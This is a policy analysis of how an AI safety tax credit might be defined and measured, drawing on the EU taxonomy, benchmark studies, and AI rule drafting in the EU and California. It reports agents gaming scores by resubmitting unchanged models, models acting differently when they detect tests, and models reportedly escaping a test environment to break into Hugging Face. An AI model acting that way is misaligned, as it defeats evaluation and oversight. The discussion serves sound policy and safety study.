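Red-teaming has this problem. If testers find 200 ways round a model's safeguards, the testers may be very good or the safeguards may be very weak. Paying a credit for each weakness found would reward developers for building models with weak safeguards, but requiring a low count would reward them for not looking hard. To interpret the count, officials would need to know how hard the testers tried.

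The subgroup reported that some company-rating providers made a related mistake when applying the existing taxonomy's minimum safeguards. They treated a company as compliant if it had no public controversies over human rights, which mostly tests whether journalists have investigated the company. An AI developer that lets no outsider examine its models could have an equally clean record.

### Harm tests and conduct that belongs to the company

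The harm test would have been more complicated than the environmental one. The subgroup wanted to apply it between sub-objectives as well as between objectives, so a company that paid living wages couldn't qualify if it undermined collective bargaining. The subgroup admitted that meeting the test for every sub-objective would be very challenging and that a solution was still needed.

Some topics, such as tax avoidance and respect for trade unions, didn't fit any activity because they concern how a whole company behaves and can't be tied to particular turnover or spending. The subgroup moved these into the minimum safeguards. An AI safety list would have to do the same with protection for employees who report dangers, for example, because that isn't part of any one research project.

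The subgroup then offered two ways to connect the social and environmental lists. Under the looser model, a social activity would face detailed social harm tests but only general environmental safeguards, and a green activity would face detailed environmental harm tests but only general social safeguards. Under the stricter model, every activity would face both sets of harm tests. In the consultation, 40% of respondents preferred the looser model and 31% the stricter one. The looser model would let more activities in, but a mining company could choose whichever list was easier and do the minimum on the other.

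Some critics also feared that the EU would use the criteria to decide who received subsidies. The Platform replied that this was not the intention at the time, but agreed that using the criteria for subsidies would affect companies more strongly than use by private investors alone. An AI safety credit would use its criteria this way from the start, so its drafters should expect similar but stronger objections.

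### How the plan stalled

EU lawmakers had asked the Commission for its own report on extending the taxonomy by the end of 2021, but the Commission did not deliver it. Bloomberg's 2022 article *Europe To Put Key Plank Of ESG Rulebook On Hold Amid Infighting* reported that officials shelved the social taxonomy because the fight over gas and nuclear power had left little appetite for another fight that would probably be worse. Hugo Gallagher of Eurosif, a sustainable investment association, said a social taxonomy would have to cover nearly every sector and called the amount of technical work "daunting".

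Arms makers were meanwhile pressing to be included in the EU's sustainable investment rules, citing the need to arm Ukraine. The subgroup had suggested international weapons treaties as one source for a list of always harmful activities, so this argument would have been hard to avoid.

Capital Monitor's *EU Social Taxonomy* adds the energy crisis as a reason for the delay, and says some people thought other laws already covered the same goals. Thirteen organisations asked the Commission in June 2023 to publish the missing report, according to Bloomberg's *EU Faces Pressure to Revive Its Social Investing Rulebook* (2023). The Commission never officially confirmed that it had dropped the project, according to NordSIP, a Nordic investment news site, and no social criteria are known to have followed.

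The political explanation relies heavily on unnamed sources, but it is plausible and consistent with the technical one. Without a measurement, officials would have had to negotiate each threshold, as with forestry, and a Commission tired of negotiating had good reason not to start.

Social thresholds may still be possible. The subgroup planned to rank the objectives, then write criteria for the first of them and a few sectors. That would have been a small trial of whether experts could agree on a threshold, but the Commission stopped the work before anyone had tried it.

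## What AI research shows about measuring safety work

The EU's 100-gram limit for electricity works because engineers can measure or calculate what a power station emits. An AI safety list would need two such quantities, one to show whether an activity makes AI safer and one to show whether it does significant harm by making AI more capable. The draft of the shelved social taxonomy had no common unit and left a threshold blank. AI researchers do have hundreds of benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers, but it is often unclear what the scores measure.

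*Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, raised the problem. A commenter recommended X-Risk Sheets, a questionnaire for researchers who claim that their paper reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe. The questionnaire makes researchers explain their claim but doesn't test it. According to a comment on another forum post, *Beware safety washing*, testing is hard because nobody yet knows the correct approach to AI safety, whereas anyone can look up a company's carbon emissions.

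### How the safetywashing study worked

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability, meaning broad knowledge and reasoning. If they don't, a developer can raise its "safety" score simply by training a bigger model.

"Safetywashing" first gives each of 26 chat models a capabilities score, based on its results on ordinary capability benchmarks such as school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. The paper puts the results on a common scale and applies principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of results on which the models differ most. A model's capabilities score is its value on that combination. The score accounts for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results.

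They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capabilities score. Here is an invented example with five models, where a higher score is always better or safer.

| Model | Capability rank (5 = most capable) | Truthfulness score | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 35 | 60 |
| B | 2 | 48 | 75 |
| C | 3 | 44 | 40 |
| D | 4 | 61 | 70 |
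| E | 5 | 70 | 55 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the gap between a model's two ranks. The truthfulness ranking matches the capability ranking except that B and C are swapped, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. For jailbreak resistance, Σd² is 26 and the correlation is −0.3. A developer that replaces model A with model E doubles its truthfulness score without doing any safety research, and its jailbreak resistance falls slightly.

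A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. Random numbers would also correlate weakly with capability.

### Which benchmarks tracked capability

Ren and colleagues found high correlations for about half of the safety benchmarks they examined. These are some of their results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.89 |
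| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
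| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. The top four safety benchmarks therefore correlated with capability at least as strongly as two capability benchmarks typically did with each other.

The improvement on these four may still be useful, since users are better off with a model that repeats fewer misconceptions. But it would probably have happened anyway, so the public has little reason to pay for it.

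The name of a safety topic was a poor guide to what its benchmarks measure. In BBQ, a test of social bias, one set of questions had a correlation of −0.37 and another had 0.77. Researchers commonly measure calibration, which is whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, in two ways. The first measure had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy and the second had 0.96, because the second also rewards correct answers. A list of topics like the eight in the American tax proposal would let a company choose whichever measure suited it.

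Ren and colleagues name grant applications as one source of safetywashing, and a tax credit would create the same temptation.

The method has weaknesses as a basis for a legal test. The capabilities score has no fixed unit because it depends on which models are in the sample, so the same model would score differently alongside newer ones. Correlation also doesn't measure how much a score changes. A reader of the study's online summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, pointed out that nobody would advertise a tiny improvement, even if capability explained it well.

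The study compares models, but a tax credit pays for work. A tax authority would therefore want to compare a model's scores before and after the funded work, using the same starting model. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers would follow such a rule, because researchers have drifted away from similar norms before. A tax authority could better enforce the rule because it can refuse to pay.

### Newer studies of the benchmarks

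*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) partly confirmed these results with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were often more closely related to capability than to other tests of the same property. More capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The main patterns held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

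Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often disagreed, much as ESG ratings do. The scoring method sometimes mattered more than the subject. Tests graded by another AI model resembled one another more than tests of the same property did. They don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made, since "bias" may cover several different properties. Even so, a criterion in a legal list that asks for improvement on "a recognised bias benchmark" could mean many things.

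Scoring rules can also reward a useless model. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which tests whether a model can judge the safety of actions recorded from an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks). About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. R-Judge's main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of unsafe records that the model catches and the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time, so its F1 is 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

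Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. With seven models, there appeared to be a clear trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Their most encouraging result is that AgentHarm agreed fairly well with a separate jailbreak test (0.72, after they allowed for the models' general knowledge). Different tests may therefore be able to measure compliance with harmful requests consistently.

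A weak agent can look safe because it can't do much. For example, an agent that can't find the payment button won't send money to a fraudster. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) studied eight models that operate phones. One of its measures correlated strongly with general capability (0.906), while a conditional measure of safety correlated only weakly (0.239). Eight models are too few for firm conclusions, but an AI safety list would need measures that separate caution from incompetence in this way.

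An AI agent can recognise that an action is unsafe and still take it, so a test of whether it knows the safety rules would miss this failure. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, notes that agents did this in several of them.

Even a good benchmark score measures actual harm only indirectly. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly on pass or fail rates and only 36 distinguish between levels of severity. They suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real use. In their data, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, answered 4.9% of hateful requests, which made up 0.14% of real conversations, and 15.2% of sexual requests, which made up 5.93%. The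 failure rate for sexual requests is about three times as high, but the product is about 130 times as high. (The paper reports a much lower product for sexual content than its own formula gives.) Neither the failure rate nor the product measures how harmful each answer would be.

### Training from human feedback

If an AI safety list copied the EU's harm test, which doesn't weigh harms against benefits, the hardest case would be training from human feedback, in which people choose between a model's answers. It is the best-known form of alignment training, but it also made chatbots into popular products.

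The best case for failing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with its popularity. People prefer competent answers, so training a model to please them also makes it more useful. The safetywashing study fits this argument, since its preference tests had correlations of 0.79 and 0.62 with capability. In a discussion of *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, one commenter guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. ChatGPT raised OpenAI's valuation and set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and the commenter credited most of its success to RLHF. On this view, a subsidy for RLHF would have funded safety researchers to help start the race that now worries them.

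Christiano (2023), who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) from 2017 to 2020, still defends that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. The post argues that developers who want a model to do what people intend need some way to train it on human judgements, and that they can't study where such training fails until they have built it. It also argues that RLHF mattered little commercially at the time, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well. A comment on the post argues that OpenAI's ChatGPT team would have adopted RLHF or something equally good anyway. If so, the early safety work did little to speed up the AI race, and the world got a safety tool sooner.

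Christiano's side has the better argument about whether the research was worth doing, but that doesn't mean the public should subsidise it today. Companies now have a strong commercial reason to train models that people like. The $10 billion figure is one person's guess, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the method.

A test score would not have detected the alleged harm either. The commenter's complaint is about investment and competition, which researchers don't measure when they give a model the same mathematics exam before and after training. A measured harm test can therefore detect only direct gains in capability. Excluding work for its wider effects on the AI race would require an explicit ban in the law, like the one on coal power.

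For everything else, judging each project by its results would make more sense than passing or failing a whole method. Training would be a good candidate for public money if it made a model much less likely to deceive its users with little change in its general ability, but not if it mostly made the model more popular.

### How long a measure lasts

A threshold also has to stay meaningful until somebody revises it. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, measures capability, so a harm criterion might use a test like it. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, the best score was about 5% when the set launched in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the set saturated, meaning it could no longer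 tell the best models apart.

The problems changed during those 14 months. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 and removed seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). If all 19 had been impossible to get right as originally marked, a perfect system would have scored only 62% on the old set. These changes could therefore explain some of the final jump, but not the earlier progress. GPT-5 Pro had reached 13% on the old set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%.

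OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI used for the earlier scores. This access could make cheating easy, though Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved only 25% of the problems OpenAI could see, compared with 55% of those it could not. A government should still hold back part of any test from companies that use the results to claim money.

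The EU must review its criteria for transitional activities at least every three years. If officials had set a limit based on Tier 4 when it launched, the limit would have been useless for almost two years before the first compulsory review. The EU also took almost three years to write its first climate criteria.

If officials replaced the test, they would have to renegotiate any legal limit based on its scores. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) introduced a harder benchmark of 68 unsolved problems, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. A limit of, say, 50% would mean something very different on that benchmark than on the old test.

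Some safety benchmarks may last longer than Tier 4, particularly those on which more capable models do worse. But they also become less useful over time. Desai and colleagues had to exclude four of their 56 benchmarks because the best model scored hardly better than the average one. What a benchmark measures can also change. According to the summary of the safetywashing study, TruthfulQA seemed less tied to capability when models were weaker.

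### The study of automated alignment researchers

The most detailed recent attempt to measure safety work itself comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They set AI agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to work on ten known faults in smaller models:

- sycophancy, deception, hallucination and concealing uncertainty;
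- giving in to jailbreaks, and obeying instructions hidden in documents (prompt injection);
- power seeking and reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how someone measures success;
- social bias and privacy violations.

For each fault, the agents proposed training methods, tried them on a small model for about 30 minutes each, and used the scores to improve the next attempt. A method's score was how much of the gap between the model's starting result and a perfect result it closed. For example, a method that raises a model's benchmark result from 40% to 70% closes half of the gap.

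Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies n results and takes the nth root. A method that closed 90%, 30% and 0% of the gaps would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents could not succeed by improving on one test and ignoring the others.

The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a benchmark the agents never saw, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In some sycophancy runs, however, the agents closed only about 23% to 29% of the gap.

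Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Spending is a poor measure of how much safety a company has produced, which is a problem for a credit based on spending. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training hardware, and a human researcher cost $150 an hour. A 25% credit would pay $1 for an hour of the agent's work and $37.50 for an hour of the human's, although the agents got better results.

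The study is the closest thing so far to a contribution test for AI safety work, because it compares the same model before and after a specific intervention. Its capability check would not work as a harm test, though. The researchers rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, whereas a harm test would have to reject methods for making it better.

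The researchers also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. A company could do the same. If a model had a 10% chance of passing a test by luck on each try, 20 tries would give it an 88% chance of passing at least once. A tax authority would therefore need to see every result, not just the best one.

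### What the scores leave out

Chen and colleagues chose faults that other researchers had already described and learned to test. Their agents could not have worked on a fault that had no benchmark. Most safety testing has this limit, since 81% of the benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review cover only known risks with predefined tests. The effects of the new methods might also wear off after further training, or the methods might damage abilities that nobody checked.

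A deeper problem is that some research is hard for anyone to evaluate. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents could produce alignment research that looks convincing but contains serious errors that neither humans nor other agents notice. Developers would then believe an unsafe model was safe. This is an argument about future research, not an observed result, but it also applies to the tax credit, because an official who can't tell good research from bad would pay for both.

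Models can also behave differently when they notice signs that a situation is artificial, so a good test score may not reflect their behaviour elsewhere. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model more likely to recognise a test. This precaution is sensible, but it depends on being able to detect when a model recognises a test.

### Which activities have a usable measure

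Officials can already measure alignment training if it targets a specific, well-described fault. They could compare the same model before and after training, on several benchmarks and one hidden test, and check that its general ability had barely changed. They can also measure defences against known jailbreaks, as long as they count refusals of harmless requests too. Desai and colleagues found that models which refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones. For work to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, officials can use tests such as WMDP. All of these measures would need replacing often, perhaps every year.

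Red-teaming and dangerous-capability evaluation produce numbers, but only an expert can judge whether the testers tried hard enough. The security of model weights depends on a company's buildings, staff and computers, so no benchmark of the model can measure it. Specialists have to inspect the defences.

Assessing interpretability research relies almost entirely on expert judgement. Ren and colleagues left transparency out of their study because it had no well-established benchmarks. Research on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors has benchmarks, but the two they examined mostly measured capability.

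A list that admitted only measurable work would therefore favour fixing known faults in existing products, which companies already have good commercial reasons to do. Like activity 9.1, it would leave out much early research.

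## How AI companies have acted when safety rules were drafted

Only experts can judge much AI safety research, and many of those experts work for AI companies. Officials writing an AI safety list would therefore have to consult companies that stand to gain from it. The EU and California both recently involved companies in writing AI rules. Neither set of rules provides money, but the drafting records give some idea of what companies ask for and whether they get it.

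### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The duties are broad, so the Commission arranged for a Code of Practice on transparency, copyright and safety to explain how to meet them. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code but must obey the law either way.

The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts, who chaired four working groups and wrote the code of practice for general-purpose AI. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

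The experts worked from September 2024 to 10 July 2025, about ten months, while the EU taxonomy's first climate criteria took almost three years. The speed suits a fast-moving technology, but it was hard on participants with few staff. The first draft came out on 14 November and drew 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission. The second draft followed five weeks after the first. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised the process as inclusive but found its pace and technical demands a barrier.

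### What changed in the safety chapter

The second draft divided risks into two lists. A company had to look for and reduce the "systemic risks" on the first list, such as help with nuclear weapons or a loss of human control over AI. It could choose whether to deal with the risks on the other list.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two campaign groups, draws on leaked lobby papers and interviews with participants. In the papers, sent to EU member states, Google and Microsoft argued in identical words that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" belonged on the optional list of risks. The third draft, published in March 2025, moved it there, so a company would have to consider discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

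As with Germany's request to loosen the gas criteria, the fact that the edit matched the request suggests but doesn't prove that the request caused it. The experts may have had their own reasons, because the AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's "high-impact capabilities", and a fairly weak model can discriminate as badly as a strong one. The two companies' identical wording suggests only that they coordinated or copied from the same source.

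Companies fought much harder over copyright. The third draft replaced a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright with "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output. A member of an AI governance non-profit told the investigators that companies' resistance to outside evaluation and risk reduction was "nothing compared to" their resistance on copyright.

Governments and politicians also objected. Euronews (2025) reported that the US government's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code. From the other side, members of the European Parliament complained that the drafts narrowed a law that elected legislators had already agreed. They called this a "dangerous, undemocratic move", according to the Italian news agency ANSA (2025).

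The final text satisfied some of the critics, including the co-chairs of Parliament's working group on the AI Act, who endorsed it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament AI Act working group co-chairs endorsed general-purpose AI code*. IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, reported that industry groups largely still found the Code too restrictive, while safety advocates found it too deferential to companies. Complaints from both sides are weak evidence that the Code is balanced, since each side has reason to complain about any text short of its ideal.

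### The complaint of privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory's main complaint is that model providers had their own workshops with the chairs. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the organisations reportedly invited. Other participants attended large online meetings, for which they submitted questions through an app beforehand and voted on which ones officials should answer. They could react with emojis but couldn't speak or write comments. Civil society groups got their own workshop after the third draft, when officials told them only minor changes were still possible.

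The Commission had promised to share the minutes of the provider workshops with all participants, but the investigators' sources said it hadn't. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had also given a few leading US companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text.

Google had made the opposite complaint in January, telling the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Both complaints can be true, because developers were outnumbered in the large meetings but had better access outside them. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society.

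The campaign groups also objected to the consultants who helped run the process. Wavestone, the lead firm, had won a Microsoft partner award while supporting the drafting, and the think tank CEPS counted Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the groups took this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could still be a political problem.

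According to insiders, the consultants mostly organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Experts who have five weeks to deal with 354 submissions will rely heavily on the summaries, but there is no known evidence that the consultants distorted any.

The Commission did not answer the groups' questions before they published their report in April. In June, Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that, according to the groups, the Commission had still not responded to their criticism. Wavestone would not say what it had done for the Commission, citing its customers' privacy.

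Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the drafting. Other groups stayed because they feared the text would be weaker without them, although they knew their presence helped legitimise it. The NGOs on the taxonomy's expert Platform had faced the same choice.

Private meetings with developers are hard to avoid, because drafters need to know which tests are feasible and companies won't discuss their security in front of rivals. But the officials could still have published a list of what each company asked for.

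### Who signed the Code

Most large developers signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta had called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and its chief lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes.

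Companies gained considerable power by threatening not to sign, since a voluntary code is useless if no large developer accepts it. A tax credit would give them a weaker form of the same power. A government that announces a credit wants companies to claim it, so officials will be tempted to relax the criteria if nobody can meet them.

In an August 2025 letter to California's governor, OpenAI (2025) cited its intention to sign the Code and asked the state not to duplicate such requirements. A company could likewise cite its place on an AI safety list to argue that it needs no further regulation.

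### California's laws on AI auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which govern who may audit AI systems for compliance with state law. A tax authority would need such auditors to check claims for a safety credit.

AB 1405 requires these auditors to register from January 2029. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would impair their judgement. They also can't staff an audit with anyone who was responsible for its subject at the audited company within the past year.

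SB 813 adds a voluntary higher grade, for which a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

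The reward for developers was originally much larger. The May 2025 version of the bill would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A person harmed by the AI would have had to prove otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

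A later version of the bill came closer to an AI safety list. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a seven-member commission that would have written two levels of standards, one for complying with the law and an "advanced" one for systems that substantially exceed it. The second level resembles the taxonomy's test of substantial contribution.

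The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for every use of AI. BSA, a software trade body, warned that the state might favour particular methods and benchmarks too early. This concern was reasonable, because many safety benchmarks measure safety poorly.

Legislators dropped both the commission and the two levels of standards. Each organisation that applies for the higher grade will instead propose its own benchmarks and methods. California will therefore decide who is competent to judge AI safety without setting the criteria they use. Two approved organisations could reach different conclusions about the same developer, much as data vendors did about taxonomy alignment.

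### What the companies' support shows

OpenAI endorsed both bills on the day Newsom signed them. The legislature had already passed SB 813 on 30 August, so the endorsement came too late to affect its text. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, admits that the company had not previously endorsed some of the bills and says it reconsidered after a recent jump in AI capabilities. The Assembly committee's July list of registered supporters of SB 813 included neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

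Developers also give up little by supporting these two laws, which mainly regulate auditors. A company's position on a law that would burden it is more informative. Both companies supported an Illinois bill that requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing and for government power to block the release of unsafe models, which goes much further than anything in SB 813.

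OpenAI's record is more mixed. In 2025 it lobbied against SB 53, a California law that makes developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue publish their plans for catastrophic risks. Anthropic endorsed it (Anthropic, 2025). In July 2026 OpenAI learned that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The next month, it asked California to make SB 53 stricter by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

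Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control systems company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could create a "moat" around OpenAI because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for compliance. OpenAI had argued in 2025 that large firms can absorb such costs and young ones often can't. But SB 53 covers only large companies, and Lehane wants national rules to spare startups, so such rules would protect OpenAI from small rivals only if legislators later extended them to those rivals. Kimura also accepted that the safeguards might be necessary, and OpenAI could easily have been motivated by both safety and competitive advantage.

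AI companies' support for binding rules also varies with the audience. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that leading AI executives met President Trump in Washington later in September 2026 and endorsed an approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight.

### How a credit would reverse the lobbying

Suppose a developer already spends $20 million a year testing its models for discrimination. If a rule makes the tests compulsory, keeping new records and answering to a regulator might cost the developer another $2 million, so it will ask officials to take discrimination off the list. If a 25% tax credit covers the tests instead, listing them could save it $5 million a year, so it will ask officials to add them. Its view of whether discrimination is a serious risk may be the same in both cases.

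The Code of Practice is therefore a poor guide to what companies would ask of an AI safety list. The pressure to put gas and nuclear power into the taxonomy is a better guide, because the industries and governments behind it wanted a benefit. AI has at least one similar case. In April 2026, Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reported that OpenAI backed another Illinois bill, which would protect developers from some lawsuits over disasters if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI already published reports on the safety of its models, so it would have had to do little more to meet the reporting condition.

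A credit would probably face less resistance than the Code did. Writers had a direct interest in strict copyright rules, and rights groups fought to keep discrimination on the compulsory list. Taxpayers would bear the cost of a weak entry in a tax credit, but few would notice it. Other developers would have little reason to object and might want the favour returned when they proposed their own entries.

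A fixed budget would give developers a reason to point out weak entries on the list. If a government set aside $100 million a year and developers claimed for $400 million of work, each would get back 25% of its claim. If a weak entry then brought in another $100 million of claims, the rate would fall to 20%, and a developer with $40 million of qualifying work would get $8 million instead of $10 million. Developers would also have a reason to oppose good entries, since they would also lower the rate.

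### Relying on claimants for expertise

SB 813 requires the state's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. Competitors may correct one another's exaggerations about a particular method, but they are less likely to correct a definition that favors them all.

Civil society held only about 9% of the seats on the European committee writing technical standards for the AI Act, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025).

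Outside evaluators often depend on the developers too. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack using about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, including one from the same family as the models that carried out the attack, according to a news item on the California Senate website. That doesn't make its findings wrong, but few evaluators could pay for such work themselves. SB 813 lets developers pay the organisations that assess them, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding instead, which would reduce developers' influence over evaluators.

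Officials can at least give the drafting to people outside the companies, as they did with the 13 experts who wrote the Code. They could also make use of the companies' different interests. An official writing criteria for interpretability could ask a developer that does little of it to look for loopholes, since that developer would gain nothing from them. This would not work for alignment training, which every large developer does and would want on the list.

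## Five AI safety activities put through the tests

Drafting an AI safety list is the easiest way to see where it would fail. The five entries below are invented. No government, company or advocacy group has proposed them, and their numbers are guesses. Companies would receive a 20% tax credit under this imaginary list. Its objective is to reduce the chance that an AI system causes serious harm because someone misuses it, steals it or cannot control it.

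Each entry has a description, a contribution criterion, a harm criterion, a safeguard and a document that the claimant must provide. Yu and colleagues advise designers of safety benchmarks to map what they can and cannot measure, so the tables also show which parts could be expressed as numbers.

One harm rule applies to most of the entries. Ren and colleagues would define AI safety research as work towards goals that are measurably separate from general gains in capability. Under the trial rule, funded work may not raise a model's average score on a set of secret capability tests by more than 2 percentage points, compared with the same model before the work. There is no good reason to choose 2 over 1 or 5, and a real drafter would face the same trouble that arose over rents in the social taxonomy.

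### Interpretability research

| Part | Draft text | Could it be a number? |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Research into how a trained model's internal parts produce its answers, aimed at finding unsafe behaviour | No |
| Contribution | The method finds faults that an outsider has planted in test models more often than the best published method does | Yes, once there is a method to test |
| Harm | The 2-point rule | Yes |
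| Safeguard | The developer publishes the method and any failed results | No |
| Document | A research plan filed before the work starts, and the outsider's test report | No |

Suppose an outsider prepares 20 small models and secretly trains ten of them to hide information from users. A developer's new tool identifies eight of the ten and wrongly flags one of the other ten. The best published tool identifies five and also wrongly flags one. The developer's project passes the tests, as it should.

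Now suppose the developer uses the same techniques to find and remove parts of a model that contribute little to its output, which cuts the cost of running the model by 30%. The developer says it was looking for hidden behaviour, and its tool does find some planted faults. The model's scores stay the same, so the 2-point rule doesn't exclude the project, although the developer can spend the savings on making its models more powerful. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) classes research that makes language models more efficient as capabilities research. To exclude this project, the harm rule would need a second limit, on how much a project can cut the cost of getting the same performance.

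The entry also excludes good work, such as a two-year study of how models store facts, because it produces no detector to test. Drafters could admit such early research based on its description alone, but then the cost-cutting project would qualify even more easily.

### Dangerous-capability evaluations and the enabling route

| Part | Draft text | Could it be a number? |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Testing whether a model could help with weapons of mass destruction or serious cyberattacks, or could escape human control, and building tools for such tests | No |
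| Contribution | The developer has said in advance which result would change its plans, and the testers made a serious effort | The threshold, yes; the effort, only partly |
| Harm | Nobody trains a model on the test material | No |
| Safeguard | The testers' fee does not depend on the result | No |
| Document | The testers' report and the developer's dated record of its decision | No |

An outside team might test whether a model helps volunteers with no biology training to plan a dangerous experiment. The developer promises to delay the release if volunteers with the model score more than twice as high as volunteers with only a search engine. Those with the model score 1.3 times as high, so the release goes ahead. This project should earn the credit even though the team found no serious danger, because counting only alarming results would give evaluators a reason to produce them.

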